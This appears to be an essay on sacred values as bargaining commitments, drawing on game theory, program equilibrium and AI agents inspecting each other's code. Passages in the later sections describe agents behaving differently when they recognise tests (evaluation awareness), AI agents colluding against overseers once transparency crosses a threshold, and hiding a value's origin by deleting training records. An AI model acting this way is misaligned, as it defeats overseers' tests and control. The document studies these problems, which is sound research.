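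Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They suspect that "nonnegotiable demands" would give way even more easily in real negotiations, where everyone expects some exaggeration at the start, but they allow that some of these demands are honest. They say their results, which come from hypothetical questions, don't predict behaviour. The challenges to participants' values also came from researchers with nothing to gain, whereas an opponent who asked a shrine's guardian to think of good reasons for selling it might well make him angrier.

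An opponent may be able to infer how much a group values something it calls sacred without asking. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argue that "shadow pricing is inevitable", meaning that people's choices imply prices even when nobody states them. A government that calls a province priceless still has to decide how much to spend on defending it, and its rivals can read the budget. Tetlock and his colleagues also suggest that moral absolutes may be essential for social cohesion, so a community could have good reason to keep proclaiming a value that its spending contradicts.

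### Bargaining power and trustworthiness

The best experimental evidence is about trustworthiness. Observers think less of people who weigh sacred things against money, and more of people who do the right thing without first weighing what they might lose. The evidence that sacred values win better terms from an opponent is much weaker. It rests mainly on the deterrence and coalition models and on studies of violent conflict, and the experiments on protected values suggest that a patient opponent could often get around a refusal to compromise.

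The same refusal can affect A's bargaining power and its appeal as a partner in opposite ways. If A won't sell out its allies at any price, that reassures them and may also deter an enemy. If A won't accept less than 70 of the 100 units, B may give in, but B has learned nothing that would make it want A as a partner. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on what A holds sacred and who is watching.

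How A came to hold the value also matters. In the envelope game, the first player earns trust by not finding out what she could gain by defecting. An agent that adopts a sacred value to get 70 units instead of 50 has already considered what it could gain, so it can't earn trust this way. B may accept 30 because it believes A will never give way, but still avoid working with A afterwards.

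## Would a rational agent choose to make a claim sacred?

An agent that can choose its values can ask beforehand whether it would do better with a new one. It has to judge by its current goals, since it would naturally approve of the change once it held the new ones. In the 100-unit bargain, A can accept 50 units or adopt the value and get 70 if B gives in and 10 if B doesn't, so the change benefits A only if B gives in more than two-thirds of the time. A also has to subtract any losses the value causes after the bargain is over.

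### Preferences that pay because others can see them

Players can gain by wanting something other than their own payoff. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost any way of distorting a player's preferences, some degree of the distortion benefits that player if opponents can see it. A small distortion moves the player only slightly away from its best choice, which barely lowers its payoff, while the resulting change in the opponent's behaviour can affect that payoff much more.

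Suppose two firms with no production costs each decide how much to produce, and the price is 120 minus their combined output. If both maximise profit, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. Suppose instead the first firm's manager takes pride in sales and treats each unit as if it brought in 3 more than it does. If the second firm knows this, it cuts its output to 39, and the first firm makes 42 and earns 1,638. If the second firm doesn't know, it still makes 40. The first firm then makes 41.5 and earns about 1,598, slightly less than the 1,600 it would earn with a manager who cared only about profit.

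A manager can have too much of this pride. The first firm's profit peaks at 1,800 when the manager overvalues each unit by 30, and falls back to 1,600 at 60. If both owners choose their managers this way, each picks one who overvalues each unit by 24, and each firm earns only 1,152. Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998) cites a similar result by Fershtman and Judd, in which owners who reward managers for sales as well as profits end up with lower profits.

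A sacred value is an extreme distortion, and bargaining research gives more support to mild ones. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, describe a class of bargaining procedures under which a population ends up moderately tough. But an agent can refuse absolutely to compromise and still ask for a moderate amount. If A treats its claim to 55 of 100 units as sacred, B can still get 45, which it may well prefer to a fight.

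Whether an agent gains by making its preferences more aggressive or more cooperative depends on the game. Lecouteux, in a summary of his doctoral thesis in economics, reports that players have reason to become more aggressive when pushing harder makes the other side back off, as it does for the two firms. When pushing harder makes the other side push back, players tend to do better with more cooperative preferences. A therefore needs to know how B responds to pressure before it makes anything sacred.

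Most of the gain disappears if B can't see the change. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that selection eliminates responders who reject low offers unless the proposer directly observes their commitment. If the proposer can't observe it, these responders lose whatever they reject, and the proposer has no reason to offer them more.

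The rule has exceptions. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a secret contract with a delegate cannot work as a commitment under certain standard conditions, but he also considers what happens when those conditions fail. Heifetz and colleagues give an example where distorted preferences survive even though opponents observe them with some error. So B needs some evidence about A's values, but perhaps not perfect knowledge of them.

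### Changing oneself, building a successor or handing over the decision

An AI system could commit to a sacred value by rewriting its own goals, building a successor that holds the value, or giving the decision to an institution. These options differ in who can later undo the commitment and who decides what happens if talks fail.

In Segendorff's model, two nations each appoint a negotiator to bargain over a good that both enjoy, such as lower carbon emissions. The outcome depends on who decides what to do if talks fail. If the nations decide, both end up better off than if they had never negotiated. If the negotiators decide, each nation gains by appointing someone who cares less about the shared good than it does, because the other side then has more to lose if talks fail. When both nations do this, they agree to contribute less, and both may end up worse off than if they had never negotiated.

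Rewriting its own goals is more dangerous for A than building a successor that only negotiates, because the new goals would also govern what A does after talks fail. If A built the successor and kept the decision about fighting for itself, however, B would know that a failed negotiation brings it back to the original A, which would rather have 50 units than 10.

A successor that its maker can call back may still be useful. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics study a seller who bargains through an intermediary who can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his contract with the seller. Because renegotiation takes time, the seller keeps part of the advantage of using an intermediary. Bester and Sákovics find that delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough.

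A can use an institution to commit itself without changing its own goals. It might sign a contract with a heavy penalty, or use a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. As with the house buyer's bet, A may be able to get a release if it has made a mistake, but B may also be able to buy A's release.

### How a movement binds its leaders

Leaders of a human movement can't edit their followers' goals, but they can mobilise their followers, as Schelling's union officials do. They declare a claim sacred, and supporters march, donate and risk arrest for it. Rivals inside the movement are then ready to accuse the leaders of betrayal if they settle for less. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for what a leader loses at home by backing down from a public stand.

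Suppose a leader values the disputed units as much as his movement does, and staying in office is worth 80 units to him. If he settles for less than 70, there is a 75% chance that his supporters will remove him. He therefore loses 60 units on average by settling that low, the same forfeit that A needed earlier to rule out every offer below 70.

But supporters may also turn on a leader who takes them into a ruinous fight. If there is a 50% chance that they would remove him after a fight, he also expects to lose 40 of those units by fighting. He would then accept any offer above 30, and B has much less reason to give in. His commitment depends on the difference between the two penalties, and B may be able to judge that difference from how his supporters treated earlier leaders.

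Sometimes a leader commits a movement to a harder position than most of its members would choose. In Segendorff's example, people know that mass protests against a president's decision would set off a damaging political crisis. If they would rather live with the decision than face the crisis, a president with extreme views can hold out for more than most of them would. This gives them a tougher negotiator, but it may also lead to a fight they didn't want.

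Mobilisation is also hard to reverse. A leader may have called a province sacred as a tactic, but by the time of the talks many followers sincerely believe it, and he can't privately tell them that the claim has served its purpose.

### What the value costs afterwards

One drawback of making a claim sacred is that it rules out later trades. Suppose B concedes and A gets a river valley worth 70 units, 20 more than an even split would have given it. If there is a one-in-four chance that someone will later offer A 150 units for the valley, A loses 80 × 0.25 = 20 units on average by having to refuse, which cancels the gain.

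A sacred value also makes mistakes harder to correct. A might have misjudged what the valley is worth or how well B can fight. An ordinary bargainer would lower its demand when it learned the truth, but A has removed its own reason to do so. The problem is worse if A is unsure what it ought to value, since it might have worked this out had it not replaced one of its goals for the sake of a single negotiation.

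The third drawback is damage to A's reputation. If A expected to gain more than 20 units from later partners who now avoid it, A is worse off overall despite winning the bargain.

### "Never sell" and "protect at any price"

Extortion can harm A much more than any of these, and A's exposure to it depends on what its value requires. A may hold that it must never sell the valley, which restricts only A's own actions. Or it may hold that it must protect the valley even if that means giving up everything else it has.

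Suppose A owns the valley and 100 units of other goods. A third party, C, can flood the valley at a cost of 1 unit. If A is a "never sell" agent, it also cares about the valley's survival in the ordinary way and would pay up to 15 units to prevent a flood. The table compares how A behaves under the two values.

| Situation | Never sell | Protect at any price |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer who would neglect the valley offers 1,000 units | Refuses | Refuses |
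| A buyer who would guard the valley better offers 1 unit | Refuses | Sells |
| C will flood the valley unless A pays | Pays up to 15 | Pays up to 100 |
| C will take a 1% chance of flooding it unless A pays | Pays up to 0.15 | Pays up to 100 |

C can get nearly everything from the second agent, even with a small risk of a flood. That agent would hold something back only to pay for protecting the valley against others. A buyer might still think the two agents are the same, because both refuse the tempting offer.

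C still has to make its threat credible, since it gains nothing by flooding the valley after A has refused. If C would lose little by carrying out the threat, a bet of 2 units that it will do so is enough, but if it would lose 50 units, it would have to bet more than 50. A "protect at any price" value is therefore most dangerous to its holder when the protected thing is fragile and many others can reach it.

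Paying may not even save the valley. If extortionists come one after another and each demands 20 units, A runs out of money after five, and the sixth can flood the valley. Suppose instead that everyone knows A never pays, and that only one in 20 extortionists would flood the valley anyway, out of spite. If the others then don't bother to threaten A, the valley is much safer. But when C is at the dam, paying 20 units looks like the way to save the valley, so an agent that reconsiders at every threat will pay every time.

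Some human honour codes avoid this by making surrender itself the violation. Handfield describes honour as an asset that a family can keep only by strictly refusing to trade it, and observes that others may later victimise a family known to have lost its honour. Extortionists can't get money out of a family that follows such a code by threatening its honour, because paying would lose the honour too. But its members may have to fight over small insults, sometimes to the death, and the person who takes that risk often gains nothing himself.

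### Keeping to a policy without changing one's values

Some decision theorists argue that a sufficiently rational agent would need none of these devices. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. Suppose A would have chosen in advance to refuse anything below 70, expecting opponents to foresee the refusal and concede. If B offers 50 anyway, an updateless A refuses, although accepting would now give it more. It behaves like an agent with a sacred value but still cares only about units. On this view, an agent that has to rewrite its goals or send a delegate with fewer options is making up for a flaw in how it decides.

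One objection is that the policy helps only if B expects it. Selection rewards agents whose visible character leads others to treat them better, so it doesn't reward an agent for refusing 50 units when B couldn't have foreseen the refusal. An updateless agent with correct starting beliefs would take this into account, but like an agent with an adopted value, it would still need a way to show B what kind of agent it is.

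Updatelessness also does not determine which policy A should choose. A may expect B to see its commitment and make a compatible demand, but B can expect the same of A. The two agents may use different decision procedures, and if each can reason independently, neither can count on the other to arrive at the same fair division.

The deepest objection is that the agent may have chosen its policy from mistaken beliefs. Suppose A believes that 90% of opponents would concede to a demand for 70, and so expects the policy to earn 64 units on average. If only 40% concede, the policy earns 34, and A would do better with no commitment. A could plan to drop the demand if it sees evidence that few opponents concede, but opponents would then gain by producing such evidence. Any agent that acts on what it learns about others can be influenced by what they choose to show it, and an agent that ignores what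 it learns repeats its early mistakes. An updateless agent can strike a different balance between these two problems, but so can an agent that chooses how much of its claim to make sacred.

### Refusals that end when the other side is fair

A could also bind itself to refuse any offer below 50 until B makes a fair offer. After that, A would be free to sell the valley for 150 units or correct a mistake.

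In a milder version, A refuses only some of the time. If B demands 70 and leaves A 30, A refuses slightly more than two times in seven. B then expects just under 50 from the demand, so it has no reason to make it, and if B makes it anyway, A accepts most of the time. This helps when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. If B thinks it deserves 60, A has to refuse only slightly more than one time in six to make the demand unprofitable, so most of these disagreements still end in a deal.

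The table shows A's expected units for each method against different opponents. The opportunist takes as much as A's policy allows and would bind itself to 70 if A had no policy.

| Opponent | No commitment | 70 made sacred | Refuses less than 50 | Refuses 30 about one time in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Insists on an even split | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Already bound to demand 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 23 |

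Making 70 sacred is better for A than refusing to accept less than 50 only if A is more than twice as likely to meet an opportunist as an opponent who insists on an even split. Opponents already bound to 70 don't affect this comparison, because A fights them under either policy.

Opportunists may not be that common. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) modelled a population of obstinate bargainers, who make the same demand of everyone, and sophisticated ones, who adapt to each opponent. When the size of the prize was certain, selection favoured obstinate bargainers who insisted on at least half, and the outcome was an even split. In such a population, an agent that holds 70 units sacred would mostly end up in fights, because most opponents would also insist on at least half.

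However, a norm of splitting evenly can break down. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) simulated 100 bargainers who copied successful strategies and occasionally switched at random over 50,000 rounds. The population quickly settled on an even split when every bargainer was obstinate, but the split repeatedly broke down when some could adapt. A likely reason is that greedy demands earn more than fair ones when enough bargainers give way. For example, if 60% of a population adapts and the rest insist on half, someone who demands 90 of 100 units and gets nothing in a failed bargain averages 54, while a fair bargainer gets 50.

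Another advantage of a sacred value over a conditional refusal is that it leaves less to argue about. A conditional refusal requires someone to decide whether an offer is fair, and B can describe a bad offer as a fair one. If B is much better at argument than A, A may be safer with a prohibition that doesn't depend on its judgment. Human movements have a similar reason to prefer simple taboos, whose breaches are easy to recognise.

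AI agents may have less need of this simplicity. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* argues that computer systems could be much better than people both at showing others how they work and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. One of its examples is Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by betraying the other.

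The same openness would help A prove that it holds a sacred value. But if B can read A's program well enough to believe that, it can probably also read a rule that refuses bad offers and lapses when B makes a fair one. A sacred value then works better than such a rule mainly when A wants more than an even split, distrusts its own judgment of what is fair, or can show B what it cares about more easily than it can show a rule.

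## Does the commitment convince a party that can inspect it?

Suppose A has rewritten itself to treat 70 of the 100 units as sacred, and lets B inspect its code and training records as proof. B may learn what the value forbids, whether A would really refuse 50, why A holds the value, and who could still remove it. What B learns depends on what produces A's demand.

| What lies behind the demand | Would A refuse 50? | Why does A make it? | Who can undo it? |
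|---|---|---|---|
| A bluff | No | To win a larger share | A, at any moment |
| A bet with a third party | Yes | To win a larger share | The third party |
| An adopted sacred value | Yes | To win a larger share | Whoever can still rewrite A |
| A sincere sacred value | Yes | For reasons older than the bargain | Usually nobody |

An inspection that shows only whether A would refuse 50 lets B detect a bluff but nothing more. If B can also see A's reasons, it can tell an adopted value from a sincere one and may want to treat them differently.

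B can work out which deals remain possible if it knows what the value forbids. For example, if A's 70 units are a river valley and A objects only to building there, B might still get fishing rights. But the same knowledge can hurt A, because a "protect at any price" value that is visible in A's code makes A a target for extortion.

It also matters whether anyone can reverse the change. Suppose A's developer has kept a backup and will restore it if the talks drag on. Conceding now gives B 30, which is 20 more than a fight would. Waiting for the restored A gives B 50, which is 40 more than a fight would. If each month of delay shrinks B's gain over fighting by a tenth, waiting is better as long as the developer restores A within six months.

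B does better to concede once it thinks A is more likely bound than bluffing, so it doesn't need to be certain. Suppose one in ten agents demanding 70 has bound itself, the rest are bluffing, and bound agents always pass B's inspection. B should then concede to an agent that passes if fewer than one in nine bluffers also pass.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004) is the standard model of agents that can inspect each other completely. Two designers each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. The programs are in equilibrium if neither designer could do better by changing only their own program.

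Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. When both designers submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 2. If one designer switches to another program, the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 0, so neither switches.

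This test is fragile, since one extra space in the code would break the match. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that instead cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

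Two copies of the strict program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says roughly that a statement is provable if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. If there were a proof that both copies cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate. Since this can itself be proved, the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

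By the same logic, two copies of a lenient program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, end up defecting. Duclaux and colleagues also show that when the strict program meets the lenient one, the strict program defects and gets 3, while the lenient one cooperates and gets −1. The lenient program can read all of its opponent's code, but whatever its length limit, it never finds a proof of what the opponent will do. In bargaining, B's response to an inconclusive inspection therefore matters a great deal. If B concedes unless it can prove that A is bluffing, A can win the concession just by being hard to analyse.

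In the 100-unit bargain, readable programs can sustain almost any division. A's program might demand 70 if B's is a particular program that accepts 30 from it, and fight otherwise. B's program could accept 30 from that exact program and fight any other. If either party switched programs, the result would be a fight that left it with 10 units, so neither switches. Similar programs can sustain an even split, or 89 and 11. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) states the general result that program equilibria cover every individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

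Transparency therefore makes both aggressive and fair commitments easier to believe. A's gain from binding itself depends on what it reads in B's code. If B accepts anything above 10, A will ask for 89, but if B refuses everything below 50, A has no reason to bind itself to 70.

### What a test leaves hidden

B will often see much less than A's full code. It might put A through a thousand mock negotiations and check whether A ever accepts less than 70. But if A can tell which negotiations are mock, it can insist on 70 in those and still accept less in the real one.

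Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the game without inspection. They compare the problem to evaluation awareness, where an AI system recognises that someone is testing it.

They also ran simulations in which eight simple programs played the prisoner's dilemma with partial information about each other. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removed. Some programs cooperated only when they were at least 80% confident that their opponent was worth cooperating with. When these programs had information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated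 population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, and those that required certainty needed 1.

In these simulations, cooperation represents AI agents colluding against their overseers, so Duclaux and colleagues recommend controlling what agents can learn about each other. If hard bargaining has a similar threshold, a small improvement in inspection could make sacred values worth adopting. But these programs only chose whether to cooperate and did not bargain over shares.

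### Inner and outer commitments

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, distinguish two kinds of commitment. A subjective commitment rests on a person's own emotions and values, as when someone resolves to save for retirement. An objective commitment changes the external consequences of backing out, as when the saver puts the money in an account with a large penalty for early withdrawal.

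Fessler and Quintelier argue that objective commitments are more reliable signals than subjective ones. Outsiders can examine the terms of an objective commitment, whereas people can lie about their motives, and even sincere motives may fade. Frank argued that sustained pretence is difficult and burdensome, but Fessler and Quintelier reply that spies manage it when the reward is large enough. Honest people may also give in to a large temptation they had not foreseen. Signals of subjective commitment therefore become less reliable as the stakes rise.

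A sacred value is a subjective commitment in a person, and it would still be a motive in an AI system, but one stored in files that someone else might read. If B could interpret those files, it might be able to check A's values as easily as the terms of a bank account.

Even objective commitments can be fake. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can try to win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but Fessler and Quintelier point out that the wheel might be a spare, or that he might have another, smaller one hidden. An AI could similarly show B one copy of itself and send another to negotiate. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) notes that an agent has to demonstrate that the code it has shared actually governs its behaviour.

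### Punishing the decision to become immovable

Suppose B can see that A's sacred value is real and that A adopted it to get 70 units. B would lose 20 units by refusing and wouldn't change A's mind, so it may seem that B should concede.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI) revised in April 2025, discusses races in which agents want to bind themselves as soon as possible, a problem described in Kokotajlo's (2019) *The "Commitment Races" problem*. The essay likens an immovable agent to a rock with an ultimatum. A commenter replies that by refusing a rock's offer, B punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. While A is still free to choose, it can compare the 50 units it would get by staying flexible with the 10 it would get by adopting the value and being refused. If it expects B to refuse, it won't adopt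 the value.

This policy benefits B only if it deters enough agents. If B always concedes, it gets 30 from every agent that adopts such a value. If it always refuses, it gets 50 from each agent it deters and 10 from each one it doesn't, so it does better than by conceding if it deters more than half of them. B can lose less by using the partial refusals described earlier, turning A down slightly more than one time in three. It then averages about 23 against agents that adopt the value anyway, so it needs to deter only about a quarter of all agents.

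One reply is that A may have adopted the value before it ever considered B. Nobody could have deterred the protesters at Uluru by refusing to respect their claim, because they did not hold it as a bargaining tactic. The essay's author came to think a version of this reply might be a fatal flaw in the essay's argument. B could make an exception and concede to any agent that became immovable without knowing about the exception. B would then get 30 units instead of 10 whenever it met such an agent, and the exception wouldn't encourage more agents to become immovable, since they wouldn't know about it. But becoming immovable in ignorance of the exception would then be a winning strategy, and the race to commit might return.

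But the exception is hard to apply. An agent that hurries to bind itself before learning about B has already thought about opponents like B. Even if an AI knew nothing about B, its developer may have known a lot. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that if a more intelligent being makes an immovable agent, others will deal with the maker instead. B would therefore have to examine the developer's motives as well as the AI's.

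Another reply is that A can hide where its value came from, for example by deleting its training records. Suppose half of the agents that might demand 70 are sincere and the rest would adopt the value only if it benefited them. Even if B deterred all the would-be adopters by always refusing, it would average 30 units, the same as by always conceding. An agent with a manufactured value can therefore pass as sincere, at least while there are few such agents. The commenter answers that if most rocks are found to be agents hiding an unfair decision, other agents will start to suspect and refuse all rocks. Sincere holders would then be refused because of what the others did.

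The most serious difficulty is that B has to refuse even when refusing leaves it worse off. If B decides case by case, it will take 30 rather than 10, and A can foresee this. B therefore needs a commitment of its own, such as a reputation, an updateless policy or readable code, and A has to know about it before adopting its value. The origin objection gives A a reason to expect firm opponents, but it can't protect B if A failed to expect them.

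### Refusing to look

B can also decline to inspect A until it has settled its own demand. If B binds itself to insist on 50 and reads A's code only afterwards, A's proof comes too late to change that demand. If A knows this, it has no reason to demand 70. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommends this approach and argues that it also removes the need to hurry, since an agent can think for as long as it likes before inspecting the other.

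In the envelope game, a player earns her partner's trust by not looking at her temptation. A B that doesn't inspect A instead keeps A from gaining an advantage over it, but loses useful information. If A sincerely holds 55 units sacred, a B that has already insisted on 50 gets 10 instead of 45. B also misses any trade that would have satisfied A's value at little loss to B.

A must also believe that B hasn't looked. B can show A a rule in its code against looking, but proving that it hasn't studied a copy of A in private is much harder. B might also look by accident. The essay's author worried that an agent working out what to demand could imagine its opponent so accurately that the opponent's threats would influence the agent, and on 13 April 2025 gave the proposed solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, after finding the problem with the exception, the author wrote that commitment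 races may remain a serious problem.

### Showing only part of oneself

A has its own reasons to limit what B sees. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first could then profit from a surprise attack there. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out. If its rival thinks it is unlikely to be strong, the rival offers too little and they go to war. A faces the same problem if it holds a valley sacred and its code shows where the dam is easiest to break.

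In Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution, each party uses a program that reveals its private information only to programs that reveal theirs and keep to an agreed deal. Any party that departs from this learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it would expect if the others punished it, including efficient outcomes.

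Programs that check each other could go on checking forever. To prevent this, each one sometimes cooperates without checking, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. The programs check how others behave instead of requiring identical code, so they can also work with differently written programs from other developers. Related ideas appear in work on safe Pareto improvements, ways of bargaining that leave every party better off.

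Di Giovanni and Clifton also suggest that agents might carry out the inspection by each putting a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code but couldn't act outside it. The copies would report only what the programs had decided, and if one tried to pass on anything that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. A's copy could then confirm that A will refuse anything below 70 without revealing the weak point in the dam.

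But A may find it hard to keep its motives private. Di Giovanni and Clifton summarise economic research on "unraveling", which finds that parties who can prove what they know often end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything. An agent that held its value long before the bargain would gladly show B the records, so B would suspect any agent that withheld them. This reasoning is weaker if disclosure would harm A in other ways or if B isn't sure that A could prove its case. For example, an AI might be sincere but unable to share its training records because its developer treats them as trade secrets. But if B doesn't count missing records against A, agents have an incentive to lose theirs.

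### What verifying an AI's goals would take

To confirm that A holds 70 units sacred, B would need evidence that the value controls A's choices even in untested situations. It would also need to know that the system it inspected is the one that will act, and that nobody can swap it, switch it off or restore an older version. If B wants to treat adopted values differently, it would also need a trustworthy history of A's training.

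Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose certificates that would tell other parties about an AI agent before they deal with it. A certificate might cover which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles sensitive information. They warn that some properties may be impossible or extremely difficult to verify, and that it may be hard to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. "A will never accept less than 70" is also a claim about what an agent will never do. A certificate may also go out of date as the agent keeps operating.

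Certifiers can fail as well. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Mathematical proof would be more convincing than a certificate, but so far it works only for tiny programs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. Their programs are only a few lines long, yet the project took about two months and 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. Two of the pairings among their eight main programs still depend on an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues say much remains to be done to extend this work from toy programs to large neural networks, and they expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to help.

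A neural network's commitments needn't be written in its code. Di Giovanni and Clifton note that they may be implicit in its parameters, so AI systems trained separately by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Their paper and the one by Duclaux and colleagues describe what agents could do if they could read each other, but neither provides a way to read a goal from a trained network.

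A could avoid this problem by using a commitment that is enforced from outside. Chan and colleagues point out that one agent can put a smart contract on a blockchain, where the other can check it. This works well for transferring digital money, but a contract about a building or a valley needs a reliable source of information about the physical world. Chan and colleagues are more doubtful about commitments that depend on changing an agent's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the user could shut the agent down.

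A could also hand the negotiation to a short program that B can read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in this kind of game, where players submit programs and can make credible commitments because others can inspect the code. B then needs to understand only the program, not the model that wrote it, but it also has to know that A can't replace or overrule the program after the talks fail. If A can arrange that, it can bind itself to 70 units without changing its values. With the methods of 2025 and 2026, B could check such an arrangement for digital assets far more easily than whether A holds anything sacred.

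## How much leverage do absolutist values have in moral trade?

So far A and B have mostly wanted the same units for themselves. Parties with different moral views can sometimes strike deals in which each gives up something small for something they care about much more. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as any trade that differences in moral views make possible. In the purest cases, both parties think the deal leaves the world morally better. In one of Ord's examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor.

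Ord compares every possible deal with what the parties would do without one. In his example, Victoria wants Paul to stop eating meat, and she has to trust that he would otherwise have continued. If Paul came to believe that eating meat was absolutely forbidden, he would give it up anyway, and she would have no reason to offer him anything in return. So people can't trade a behaviour for something else if they already consider it an absolute duty.

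Absolutism can also block a trade that both sides would otherwise welcome. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers against a gun control bill and his for it. Since the gifts would cancel out, both prefer to send the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity. Even an absolutist could agree to that. But suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. To Rebecca, the combined effect of the two gifts is then the same as giving $500 to her campaign alone. Ord calculates that she should still trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign. If she ranks gun rights lexically above poverty relief, she will refuse no matter how much good Oxfam does.

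### Satiable, linear and fanatical values

A party's potential gains from trade depend on how it values additional resources. A value is satiable if limited resources can satisfy it almost completely. A value is linear in resources if twice the resources are always twice as good.

Satiable and linear values are easy to reconcile. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion (MacAskill 2025), so both groups would get nearly everything they want, and the first would have little reason to make a larger claim sacred.

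Two people with linear views have less to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. No act of worship serves both gods, so a compromise is worth little more to either of them than keeping their own resources. Both would gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob's situation is close to that of A and B dividing 100 units, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so they have more to gain by making their claims sacred.

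People with linear values can sometimes share resources through what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, though, that many more people will hold linear values in a rich future. Someone who wants a comfortable life is easy to satisfy today, but once people have the comforts they want, they may turn to preferences that can never be fully satisfied. A bargain struck early could therefore satisfy more people than the same bargain struck later.

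Under a fanatical value, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs any ordinary good. Linear values tend to be fanatical. *Better Futures* gives the example of choosing between a guaranteed utopia limited to our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better, because 0.001% of 20 billion galaxies is still 200,000 galaxies. Someone with such a view could still accept a rule against taking such gambles.

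### Caring more about a site

To see what absolutism does to a bargain, we need some account of how bargains usually turn out. The standard one is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u is the value of the deal to each party and d is the value of its no-deal outcome. Nakada (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, restates Nash's proof that no other solution meets all the conditions he set.

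Ordinary haggling can lead to the same result. Suppose two parties take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and each refusal reduces the prize to a fraction δ of its value. The proposer keeps a share x and offers the other party just enough that refusing gains nothing. The other party would keep x of the smaller prize in the next round, so that offer is δx. Therefore x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%, and the split approaches one half as the parties become more patient (as δ approaches 1). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses this example to connect the two approaches.

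Now suppose A and B have to divide a historic site, worth 0.2 to each, and a stock of other goods, worth 1 to each. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The Nash solution gives each of them 0.6. A might get the site and 40% of the other goods, and B the remaining 60%.

If A multiplied all its values by ten, this split would not change, since every product would grow tenfold and the same one would be largest. But suppose A comes to care more about the site in particular and values it at v. If A gets the site and a share g of the other goods, the product is (v + g)(1 − g), which is largest when g = (1 − v)/2, or when g = 0 if v is 1 or more.

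| Value A now puts on the site | What A gets | Worth to A by its original values | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Site and 40% of other goods | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | Site and 25% of other goods | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | Site and 10% of other goods | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 or more | Site only | 0.2 | 1 |

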